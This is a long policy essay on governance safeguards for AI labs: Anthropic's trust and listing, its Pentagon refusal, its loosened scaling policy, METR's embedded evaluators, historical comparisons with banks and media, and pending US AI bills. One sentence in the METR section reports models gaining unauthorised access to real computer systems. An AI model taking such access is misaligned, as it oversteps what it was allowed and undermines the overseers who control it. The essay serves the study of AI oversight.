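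The computing contracts matter more. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion, nearly all on computing and infrastructure, according to Zinner. That figure comes from the final prospectus. A month earlier, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) highlighted $417 billion of future leases. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year after 30 September 2026. Anthropic's cash would cover about three and a half years of bills at that rate, but the company orders capacity long before using it, and the bills will probably grow.

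Mowshowitz reports Anthropic revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, or about $1.8 billion in profit. That profit would disappear if sales fell by 11% and costs stayed the same. Anthropic could afford a bad quarter, but a long pause would be harder because the company would still have to pay for chips it had ordered to serve customers.

The chipmaker Broadcom supplies Anthropic, owns part of it and may become its lender. In March 2026, Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of cash payments on equipment it leases to Anthropic. The notes carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a Breach Period. Interest is added to the debt each quarter, so at 9% a $10 billion note would grow to about $15.6 billion in five years. Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's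 shares at the listing.

Anthropic has several suppliers that compete with one another. Amazon, Google and Microsoft together hold $269 billion of its computing contracts, according to an article Rijo links to. An investor that tried to use its chips to influence a safety decision would risk losing a very large customer. OpenAI's board had no comparable alternative to Microsoft in November 2023. Zinner cautions that the suppliers' rights do not show that anyone has used them to pressure Anthropic.

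### How the trust works

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Anthropic says that the public bears many of the risks of AI but has no contract with the company, and that ordinary company law makes directors answer only to shareholders. The trust was meant to be "a different kind of stockholder", interested in the company's mission rather than its profits. It could, for example, give managers a reason to check a model for catastrophic risks before trying to be first to market.

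Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which Delaware law allows to serve an aim rather than particular people. Its aim is the same as Anthropic's, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Most trusts have beneficiaries who can sue if the trustees neglect them. This one has none, so someone else has to be able to enforce it. Morley and colleagues, who helped design the trust, explain that the company can do so, as can groups of shareholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Members of the public cannot, so if the trustees became too lenient with Anthropic, only the company and those shareholders could take them to court.

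The listing did make it easier for shareholders to sue Anthropic's directors for neglecting the public benefit. When investors valued the company at $965 billion in May, the 2% stake needed for such a claim was worth $19.3 billion. Now that the company is listed, $2 million of stock is enough, or about 24,100 shares at the $83 offer price. Many more shareholders can therefore bring a claim, but it would still be difficult to win because Delaware holds directors to a lenient standard.

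The trust's main power is to elect and remove directors. It began with the right to elect one of five directors, and that number rose over time and as Anthropic raised more money. Since February 2026 it has had the right to elect four of seven, although one of those seats requires additional approval.

The trust must also receive advance notice of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says these included the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. The right to notice does not give the trust a veto. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says that the trust can block important decisions. It probably can, but indirectly, by relying on the directors it elected or by replacing them in time.

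The trustees can ask for any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. This right is useful to a part-time body, provided the trustees know what to ask for.

### The trustees and their directors

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees now choose their successors by majority vote, for one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about new trustees and notify the board's nominating committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Nasdaq would ordinarily require the committee's members to be independent, but Anthropic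 is exempt as a "controlled company" because of the trust's power over the board.

The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation, is the only founding trustee still serving. Paul Christiano, a founding trustee who left, now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The other current trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The fifth seat was vacant.

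The four trustees are distinguished and seem to have little need for Anthropic's approval. But unlike Christiano, none of them made a career in AI safety, although the prospectus lists it first among the trustees' fields of expertise. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. In a dispute over whether a model's test results are reassuring, the trustees would need outside help to judge the managers' answer.

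The cause of the vacancy is more troubling. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of California's Supreme Court, had become a trustee and that two founding trustees had finished their terms. In August he left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. He may have been an excellent choice for both posts, but trustees who know they might get a senior job at the company have a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. A rule barring trustees from working at Anthropic for a few years after they leave the trust would help.

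Anthropic (2026) stresses that trustees own none of its shares and are independent of its managers and investors. However, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reports that trustees are paid hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Paying them a salary is better than paying them in stock, because a salary does not rise with the share price, but a trustee who relied on it might hesitate to start a conflict.

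The trust has also left one of its board seats empty. Jay Kreps, a technology executive it had appointed, resigned in May 2026, and loops found that the trust had not replaced him by early October. Its other choices were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and, apparently, Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Dario and Daniela Amodei and an investors' representative, Yasmin Razavi, held the remaining seats.

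The empty seat left the trust without its majority for months, only because the trustees were slow to fill it. The board had six directors, three of them appointed by the trust. If those three had wanted to delay a model and the other three had wanted to release it, the vote would have tied, and the charter then in force normally let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie.

### Who can overrule the trust

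Anthropic called the trust an experiment and built in what it called a failsafe, which let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. According to Longterm Wiki, the required majority was 75% before November 2025 and has reportedly been 85% since then. Under the 75% rule, non-voting preferred shares and the trust's own shares did not count. An alternative route relied on majorities of the founders' and preferred shares.

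Under an 85% rule, anyone with more than 15% of the votes that count can block a change. Weinberg and Pau reported in August that Dario Amodei owned about 2% of the company and that the seven founders had roughly equal stakes, or about 14% in total. If Amazon's and Google's present 28% is a fair guide to the shares that did not count, the founders had 14 of the remaining 72 percentage points, or about 19%. They could then have blocked an attempt by all the other shareholders to remove the trust by this route. Amazon and Google could not have started or stopped such an attempt.

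The listing changed who votes. If the test were 85% of today's general vote, the founders would start with 50.1% and need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes. Ordinary shareholders could not reach 85% without the founders, but those with just over 30% of the Class A votes could block the founders. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, under irrevocable agreements that Rijo describes, so the founders would start with slightly more than 50.1%.

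However, the founders may not need the public's votes to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees can do so together. Employees would presumably vote with their Class E shares, which they lose if they go to work for a competitor. So the structure protects the trust well from Amazon, Google and the stock market, but much less well from the people who run Anthropic.

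This weakness is serious because employees can be very loyal to a chief executive, as OpenAI's staff were in 2023. Anthropic's staff could side with the trustees in a dispute over safety, since many joined for its mission. But they also own shares, and they know the founders far better than they know the trustees.

Anthropic says its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a filing quoted by KSL. In *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, Popular AI (2026) accepts that the structure could protect long-term research from demands for faster returns, but objects that it gives a small group great power over how people may use the company's models. Both points are fair. The founders' share protects a safety commitment as long as the founders want to keep it.

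The filing also covers what happens when the founders leave. Once most of them have gone, their special share will disappear and directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a takeover. The trust will then matter much more than it does today, and the founders will no longer be there to help overrule it.

### What critics could not see

Critics worried from the start about shareholders' power to override the trustees. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that outsiders could not tell how large a majority this required. In early October 2026, loops called on Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a related voting agreement that might have restricted the trustees' choice of directors. Later that month, Bilanz described the trust as opaque.

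A few days later, Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement with its prospectus. The filing answers much of the complaint, but it came three years after the trust began and only when the company wanted to sell shares to the public. The timing suggests that Anthropic disclosed the agreements more because of securities law than because of its own commitment to transparency.

The trust is also not publicly known to have clashed with management, so it has not yet shown that it can refuse the company. Trustees often attend board meetings and advise on safety and policy, according to Weinberg and Pau, so they may have changed plans before anyone announced them. Anthropic has also said since 2023 that it does not expect the trust to intervene in everyday business. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, ends with a commentary by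 the trustees, which gives them a regular opportunity to speak in public.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

Anthropic's best-known refusal was to a customer, the US Department of Defense, which awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company agree by the 27th to allow every lawful use.

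Dario Amodei refused. Hegseth then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government had previously used against companies linked to foreign adversaries. He also said that firms working with the military could no longer do business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Nvidia all sell to the Pentagon, so a ban that broad could have cut Anthropic off from its chips and data centres. The formal order, in March, was narrower and concerned the use of Claude in military contracts.

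Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in San Francisco suspended the label later that month. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that the court ruled on 27 August that the label was unlawful retaliation. Anthropic's separate case against the label in Washington continued.

Anthropic kept its promise at some risk to itself, whereas Google accepted the Pentagon's terms in April. The contract was a small part of Anthropic's business, worth at most about 1% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though the company was smaller in February. The label was a much bigger threat than losing the contract, and Amodei refused after Hegseth threatened to use it.

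Even so, the dispute is weak evidence about Anthropic's investors. The Pentagon was a customer with the power to punish the company, but it owned no shares, appointed no directors and did not supply its computers. Amazon and Google profit when Anthropic sells more, so they are more likely to want models released early than to want different terms for one customer. The refusal was also management's own decision, and the trust had no known part in it. It is good evidence of the founders' resolve on two particular uses of AI, but weak evidence of whether anyone else would stop them if they wanted to give way.

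### The scaling policy

Anthropic loosened a different promise in the same week. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, links a model's abilities to the safeguards the company must have in place. If a model became capable of causing a catastrophe before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic was to stop training it or withhold it. On 24 February 2026, three days before Hegseth's deadline, the company published a third version, which dropped its promise to stop regardless of what competitors did.

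Anthropic's reason was that a pause by one careful company would let less careful ones set the pace. This is a serious argument, and Sebastian Mallaby made a similar one about DeepMind. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it made the promise. By 2026 a pause would have cost the company far more. In return, the new version committed Anthropic to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models and a plan for reducing them.

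Mowshowitz found the same position in the prospectus. Anthropic will let in outside evaluators on its own initiative, but it will slow the development of the most advanced AI only if the whole industry does. He also thinks Anthropic played down the dangers of AI and its own willingness to bear costs for safety. In his reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. If the company believes this, it will find it hard to stop developing more advanced AI.

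The policy requires the board to consult the trust when approving revisions, so the trustees had a formal role in the change. This gave them no veto, but that same month they had gained the right to elect a majority of the board, and they could have used it if they objected strongly. No trustee is publicly known to have done so. They may have agreed with the company's reasoning, as the trustees at Reuters did when Thomson wanted to exceed the ownership limit.

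As with Google's revised AI principles, the company that made the promise also decided to weaken it. Anthropic's case is somewhat better because it had to take the change through its board and consult an outside body, and the new policy added reporting duties. However, the new policy removed the part of the old one most likely to cost Anthropic money.

### METR inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators now check some of what Anthropic reports. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and it planned an independent review with the evaluator METR. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and it compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks.

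Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* under those terms on 5 November. The report estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and it attributes most of the increase to AI that helps with the research.

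Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, arguing that it could help other developers move faster. The concern is reasonable, since publishing a faster way to build AI is unlikely to make the world safer. But the redactions prevented outsiders from checking the most important part of METR's reasoning. Even short redactions can remove the evidence that matters most. METR was still free to publish its conclusion and tell readers how much was missing.

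METR also criticised the company directly. In a November review, it said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's research was speeding up. Anthropic had promised such reports when it loosened its scaling policy. They were the main replacement for the old promise, and within months one of them was inaccurate on an important point. On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's criticism may have contributed to that decision, although Anthropic did not credit it.

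METR has much broader access to Anthropic than Apollo Research and Transluce have to OpenAI. Anthropic's other evaluators also have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. METR cannot stop a release, but it can give directors and trustees an account of the company that does not come from Anthropic's managers. Unlike bank examiners, METR's staff are there at the company's invitation.

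## What held, what failed, and how far it carries over to AI

Most of the protections at banks, drug companies and newspapers had firmer legal backing than METR's place inside Anthropic, but owners still got around many of them. The table compares ten arrangements, with related companies sharing a row.

| Case | Tool | Who appoints | Who enforces | Who can amend | Who funds | Pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
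| British ring-fenced banks | Ring-fence set by law | Parent, but half the board must be independent | PRA | Parliament, Treasury, PRA | The bank's own deposits and capital | Rescue of SVB UK; lobbying | Held, with one permanent exemption; ministers plan to loosen it |
| American banks, 2007–09 | Legal caps on dealings with affiliates | Parent | Federal Reserve | Congress; the Fed could exempt | The bank's own deposits and capital | Collapse of credit markets | The Fed repeatedly waived the caps |
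| Genentech and Chugai | Contracts with Roche; minority shareholders | Roche could take over Genentech's board; it nominates under half of Chugai's | The subsidiary; minority shareholders on price | Roche and the subsidiary together | Own sales; Roche sets Genentech's budget since 2009 | Takeover bid for Genentech; nothing similar at Chugai | Roche absorbed Genentech; Chugai is still listed |
| McNeil | Quality unit with legal power to reject drugs | McNeil | FDA | FDA | McNeil and J&J | Merger with Pfizer's brands; emphasis on output | The unit kept its power but was slow to find faults |
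| The Times, The Wall Street Journal and CBS News | Outsiders' consent to a change of editor (none at CBS) | Owner, with that consent | Government at The Times; committee at the Journal; FCC at CBS | Government at The Times; company and committee at the Journal | Owner | Owners wanted different editors | Two editors resigned; The Times lost its directors; the Journal's committee survived |
| Reuters and Sky News | Veto share and reserved income; funding guarantee and board | Owner, after consulting trustees or with the board's consent | Trustees; Sky News Board | Owner, with their consent | LSEG and the parent; Sky and Comcast | Thomson's purchase; losses at Sky News | Trustees admitted Thomson; income secured; Sky's guarantee ends in 2028 |
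| Ben & Jerry's | Purchase contract; independent board | Independent directors chose successors; owner chose the chief executive | Mostly the company itself | Disputed | Unilever, then Magnum | Political statements | All independent directors gone; most claims dismissed |
| DeepMind | Unpublished contract; Google's principles | Google | Nobody known | Google, for its principles | Google | Race with OpenAI; Pentagon contract | No separate company; weapons pledge dropped |
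| OpenAI | Nonprofit control; special shares | The nonprofit's board | State attorneys general | Company and foundation, with notice to California | Investors and customers | Staff revolt; investors' demands | Board backed down in 2023; nonprofit kept control in 2025 |
| Anthropic | Trust-elected directors; investors' shares without votes | Trust (four seats), founders (three) | The company and some shareholders | Apparently founders and employees together | Investors and customers | Pentagon ultimatum; competition | Refused the Pentagon; loosened its scaling policy; trust untested |

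### How owners got their way

Owners got around rules mostly by asking whoever enforced them for an exception, which was then granted. They seldom broke a rule openly. The Federal Reserve exempted banks from its lending caps, the Treasury changed the law for HSBC, ministers released Murdoch's company from its undertakings, and Reuters' trustees accepted Thomson as an owner. Those who granted the exceptions all had respectable reasons. But owners tend to ask when refusing looks harmful, and in banking that was just when depositors most needed the rule.

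Loss of standing is less common in these cases but more damaging when it happens. The Ben & Jerry's directors lost most of their claims because of it, and DeepMind's 2014 agreement may have had the same defect. It is also one of the easier problems to prevent, since the contract can both name an outsider who may sue and require the owner to pay the legal fees, as the Wall Street Journal's agreement did.

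Naming an enforcer does not help much if the protected person agrees to leave. Editors at The Times and the Journal resigned before any outsider voted on their dismissal, and two of OpenAI's outside directors gave up their seats even though no investor could remove them.

Budget cuts and reorganisations are the hardest moves to challenge, because companies often make them for ordinary reasons and an outsider can rarely prove that one was a punishment. Google could move its responsibility staff to another division without announcing any change in its safety commitments. The Journal and Sky News are partly protected, because outsiders must approve a material change to the top editor's duties. Neither arrangement covers the reporters below the editor, and protecting only the head of a safety team would likewise leave the rest of the team exposed.

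The protections that held up best tended to concern something an outsider could observe or count. British regulators can see whether deposits are funding an investment bank, and Reuters' trustees can check whether the licence fee has fallen. Even at Ben & Jerry's, the two claims that survived in full were about specific sums of money. Promises to respect autonomy, culture or a social mission gave the owner more room to argue about their meaning. There are exceptions. The rule on dismissing the Journal's editor was specific, but News Corporation still got the editor it wanted.

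### Quiet successes and quiet failures

Counting the failures in the table would not give a reliable failure rate, because failures are better documented than successes. The Ben & Jerry's dispute produced hundreds of pages of court filings, and McNeil's managers had to hand their emails to Congress. Chugai has spent 24 years under Roche without a comparable fight, and very little of that history made the news outside Japan.

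The public record can also understate failures. A safety researcher who accepts a payment and signs a confidentiality agreement may leave no public trace of one, and DeepMind's contract with Google is still secret. Working out how often such arrangements fail would require a list of every protected subsidiary, including the uneventful ones. No such list exists, but a Texas electricity company and a study of foundation-owned firms give some idea of what the well-known disputes leave out.

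### Oncor and its bankrupt parent

Oncor delivers electricity in Texas. In 2007 a group of investment firms bought its parent, TXU, which became Energy Future Holdings (EFH). According to an editorial in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram, consumer advocates insisted on a ring-fence so that losses at the group's power stations would not harm the delivery business. EFH owned 80% of Oncor but held only two of the eleven seats on its board.

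The power stations did lose money. Energy Future Holdings filed for bankruptcy on 29 April 2014 (*Form 10-K*, 2014), as did most of its subsidiaries, but Oncor did not. In its 2017 accounts, Oncor said it believed the ring-fence reduced its exposure to the proceedings. Lehman's London subsidiary, by contrast, had collapsed on the day its parent filed.

The bankruptcy also put Oncor up for sale. Two attempts failed, the second because the winning bidder could not get regulatory clearance, according to Jones Day, the law firm that advised Oncor. The Californian energy company Sempra completed its purchase on 9 March 2018. The deal terms in a Sempra filing again called for a majority of independent directors, seven of thirteen.

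This success under severe pressure carries over to AI only in part. Oncor had a regulated income from delivering electricity, whereas a technology group may control all of its lab's income. EFH's creditors also wanted Oncor to stay healthy, because its sale would help to pay them, and they had no reason to want its directors to compromise on safety.

### Companies owned by foundations

Industrial foundations are nonprofits that own and control ordinary businesses, mostly in northern Europe. In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), Hansmann and Thomsen were struck by how many successful companies had long been completely controlled by boards that appoint their own members. OpenAI's foundation has much the same form.

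An earlier version of their study, *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, notes that previous research had found foundation-owned companies to be about as profitable, on average, as investor-owned ones. Its own sample was 113 foundation-owned companies in Denmark, and it compared their foundations with one another using a composite measure called "managerial distance". A foundation scores high if its structure makes its board look at the company roughly as an outside investor would, and low if the board is closely tied to the company's management.

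Hansmann and Thomsen found a "positive, significant, and robust association" between a company's economic performance and the distance between the company and the foundation that controls it. The study shows that a company controlled by a self-appointing board can succeed commercially over long periods, though the Ben & Jerry's filings might lead a reader to doubt it. The finding also counts against the overlap at OpenAI, where most of the foundation's directors sit on the company's board. The association does not prove that distance causes profits, since a thriving company may find it easier to maintain that distance.

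The study's explanation is that distance from management works because it leads the foundation's board to think like a profit-seeking owner. A foundation board with the power to halt an AI lab's model has to be willing to think differently. Separating it from management might help it spot weak managers without making it more willing to accept a loss for the sake of safety. The study measured economic performance, so it cannot settle that question.

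### What is different about AI

Ben & Jerry's could criticise its owner without using much of the owner's equipment. An AI lab needs chips to train, run and safety-test its models, so a parent that supplies the chips can affect all three. A lab with several competing suppliers, such as Anthropic, is better placed, but a wholly owned lab would probably need its parent's agreement to sign a large contract with a rival supplier.

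Unlike most bank and factory staff, AI researchers are scarce and rivals will hire them quickly, so a parent that overrules them may lose much of what it paid for. This is the best support for Hassabis's view that influence can work better than formal structure. But staff can use this leverage for whatever they want, and at OpenAI in 2023 nearly all of them used it against the board that was supposed to put the mission first.

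Courts are also slow compared with the AI industry. Ben & Jerry's directors waited 21 months from their second lawsuit to the main ruling. If a lab's directors wanted three months of testing and had to wait that long for a judge, the parent would have released the model long before, and damages would come too late. A useful protection has to keep the model unreleased while the two sides argue.

Banks and drug makers need a licence and must admit inspectors, which gives depositors and patients some protection. Outsiders whom an AI model might harm have less protection, because no US federal statute yet requires a licence to release an advanced model. An executive order in June 2026 made government reviews of such models voluntary, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). McNeil could buy back its faulty packs, but a company cannot retrieve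 every copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) once it has published them.

### Three answers to the Pentagon, and xAI

Google and OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful" use of AI, while Anthropic refused. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a parent company, so ownership alone cannot explain why they gave different answers.

Having a parent company may still have mattered at Google, but the three companies differed in too many other ways to tell how DeepMind would have answered on its own. Anthropic's founders control their company, while Google's lab is one part of a much larger business. Google also signed after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, which may have changed its view of the risk. It would help to see one lab face the same demand before and after a takeover.

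Elon Musk's lab xAI is a poor test of how ownership affects a lab, although it comes close to a before-and-after case. Musk founded it in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, citing CNBC, reports that records filed with Nevada's secretary of state show xAI gave up that status in May 2024, while Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI. The press did not report the change until the following year.

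SpaceX announced on 2 February 2026 that it had acquired xAI (*Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger*, Berg, 2026). xAI needed a richer owner, as Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, much of which came from Musk's other businesses. According to The D&O Diary's *The SpaceX–xAI Merger* (2026), the merger involved two new Nevada companies in which Musk was the majority shareholder, and Nevada law is comparatively friendly to managers.

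xAI gave up its public benefit status 21 months before SpaceX bought it, so the acquisition cannot have caused that loss. Musk also ran both companies, so xAI had no independent management for SpaceX to overrule. The case does confirm that the legal form offers little protection when the people who control a company no longer want it and no outsider has a veto.

### A lab that loses half its chips

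Suppose a technology company owns all of an AI lab. Four of the lab's seven directors are independent. The parent supplies 100,000 chips. The lab uses 40,000 to run existing products, 40,000 to train the next model and 20,000 to test models for safety. The directors vote to delay a new model for 12 weeks of tests on those 20,000 chips, or 240,000 chip-weeks. The parent then cuts the supply to 50,000 chips, citing other priorities.

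Existing customers still need 40,000 chips, so 10,000 remain. If the directors use them all for testing, the tests take 24 weeks and training stops. If they use half for testing and half for training, the tests take 48 weeks. The directors' options depend on which protections the lab has.

| Tool | Can the directors keep the model back? | Can they recover the chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent majority alone | Until the parent replaces them | No |
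| Public benefit corporation | Until the parent replaces them | No |
| Outside trust that elects the majority | Yes | No |
| Veto share over charter changes | Yes, if the charter gives them control of releases and protects their seats | Only if the veto also covers computing cuts |
| Guaranteed computing contract that an outsider can enforce | Not by itself | Yes, if a court orders the parent to supply them |
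| Safety unit with a legal power to reject models | The unit can, whatever the directors decide | No |
| Ring-fence supervised by a regulator | Depends on the regulator's powers over releases | Yes, if its rules cover cuts made in retaliation |

If the lab had minority shareholders, they could sue the parent for moving chips to its own projects at their expense, but they might be just as annoyed with the directors for delaying the model.

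The computing contract needs to be worded so that the outside enforcer can get a court order for the chips themselves. If a court orders the parent to pay damages to a lab it wholly owns, the money only moves within the group, and the parent can take it back through a dividend or a smaller budget. Britain's current rule on shared services would not fully cover this case either, because it deals with trouble elsewhere in the group, whereas here the parent is reacting to the lab's own decision.

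A firm power over releases changes the parent's incentives. If the parent can replace the directors, it can release the model next week, so cutting the chips doesn't delay the release. If an outside trust protects the directors, the cut lengthens the parent's own delay from 12 weeks to at least 24, which gives it a good reason to return the chips. Tired directors might still give in or approve less thorough tests, much as McNeil's quality unit accepted weak explanations even though no one had taken away its authority.

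The parent could also build the next model in another division, as Google could have done at Google Brain before the merger with DeepMind. Even with a trust, a veto share and a computing contract, the lab's directors control only the lab's models, and the parent can give its chips to a division that has made no safety commitment. Preventing this requires a rule that applies to the whole group, which the lab has no power to make.

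### Enforcement from Washington

Companies have already made a first set of group-wide commitments, but they can abandon them. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to form internal safety-monitoring teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 January 2027 they must have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls, and they will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

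These pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. Microsoft and Amazon, which supply much of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power, are not among the six. At Google, the independent committee would presumably belong to Alphabet's board, since DeepMind has no known board of its own. The committee could learn of a dispute inside the lab, but its members would owe their duties to the parent.

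Three bills in Congress would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so California could keep enforcing its own.

The SAFE AI Act is the most demanding. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November and are still taking comments on the text. "No industry gets to police itself," Representative Sara Jacobs said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Under the outline, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and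 the government could require a company to limit how fast its models' abilities grow. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. The act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and private verification organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues say the approval requirement would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act also relies on private verifiers but sets no binding federal safety standards.

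In the lab example, the SAFE and MONITOR bills would reduce what the parent gains by dismissing the directors, because the new board would still need a model that satisfied the government. The bills would also cover a model the parent built in another division. A release rule would not restore the lab's chips, though the government's evaluators might notice that testing had slowed. Liability could also help by making the parent weigh harm to outsiders before it overruled the lab.

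Supporters of FRONTIER prefer a lighter approach. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that detailed technical standards would soon be out of date, and that specialist firms have more expertise and capacity than a government department. Under the bill, licensed verifiers would judge whether a developer's safety framework was adequate, and an auditor would certify that the developer followed it. The Commerce Department would step in only when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

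That leaves much to verifiers who will want repeat business from a few large developers. The July version of the bill, since revised, at least provided for a yearly report to Congress on the verifiers' independence from the industry, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). It included penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, which state attorneys general could also enforce. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, welcomed the July bill but objected that it had dropped protections for whistleblowers. Those protections matter especially inside a subsidiary, where an employee may be the only person able to tell a regulator why a test ended early.

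Another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, criticised the July bill for letting the Commerce Secretary appoint the chief regulator without Senate confirmation. Commenting on a different proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that a federal assessment requirement would constrain labs only as far as the agency had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. It also suggested that government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private assessment industry, since they would have only about five leading labs to cover.

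The main complaint about the SAFE AI Act is that it would take effect too slowly. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If that happened in January 2027, they would start in July 2028.

Giving these powers to the federal government has a more basic drawback, which is that the administration enforcing the rules also buys AI for the military. In 2026 it punished Anthropic for keeping two limits on how its models could be used. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), objected to export controls that the government had imposed on one of Anthropic's models ad hoc and without due process. He also thought an earlier bill would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. The three current bills would leave stronger state laws in force, so a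 state attorney general could still act if the Commerce Department did not want to.
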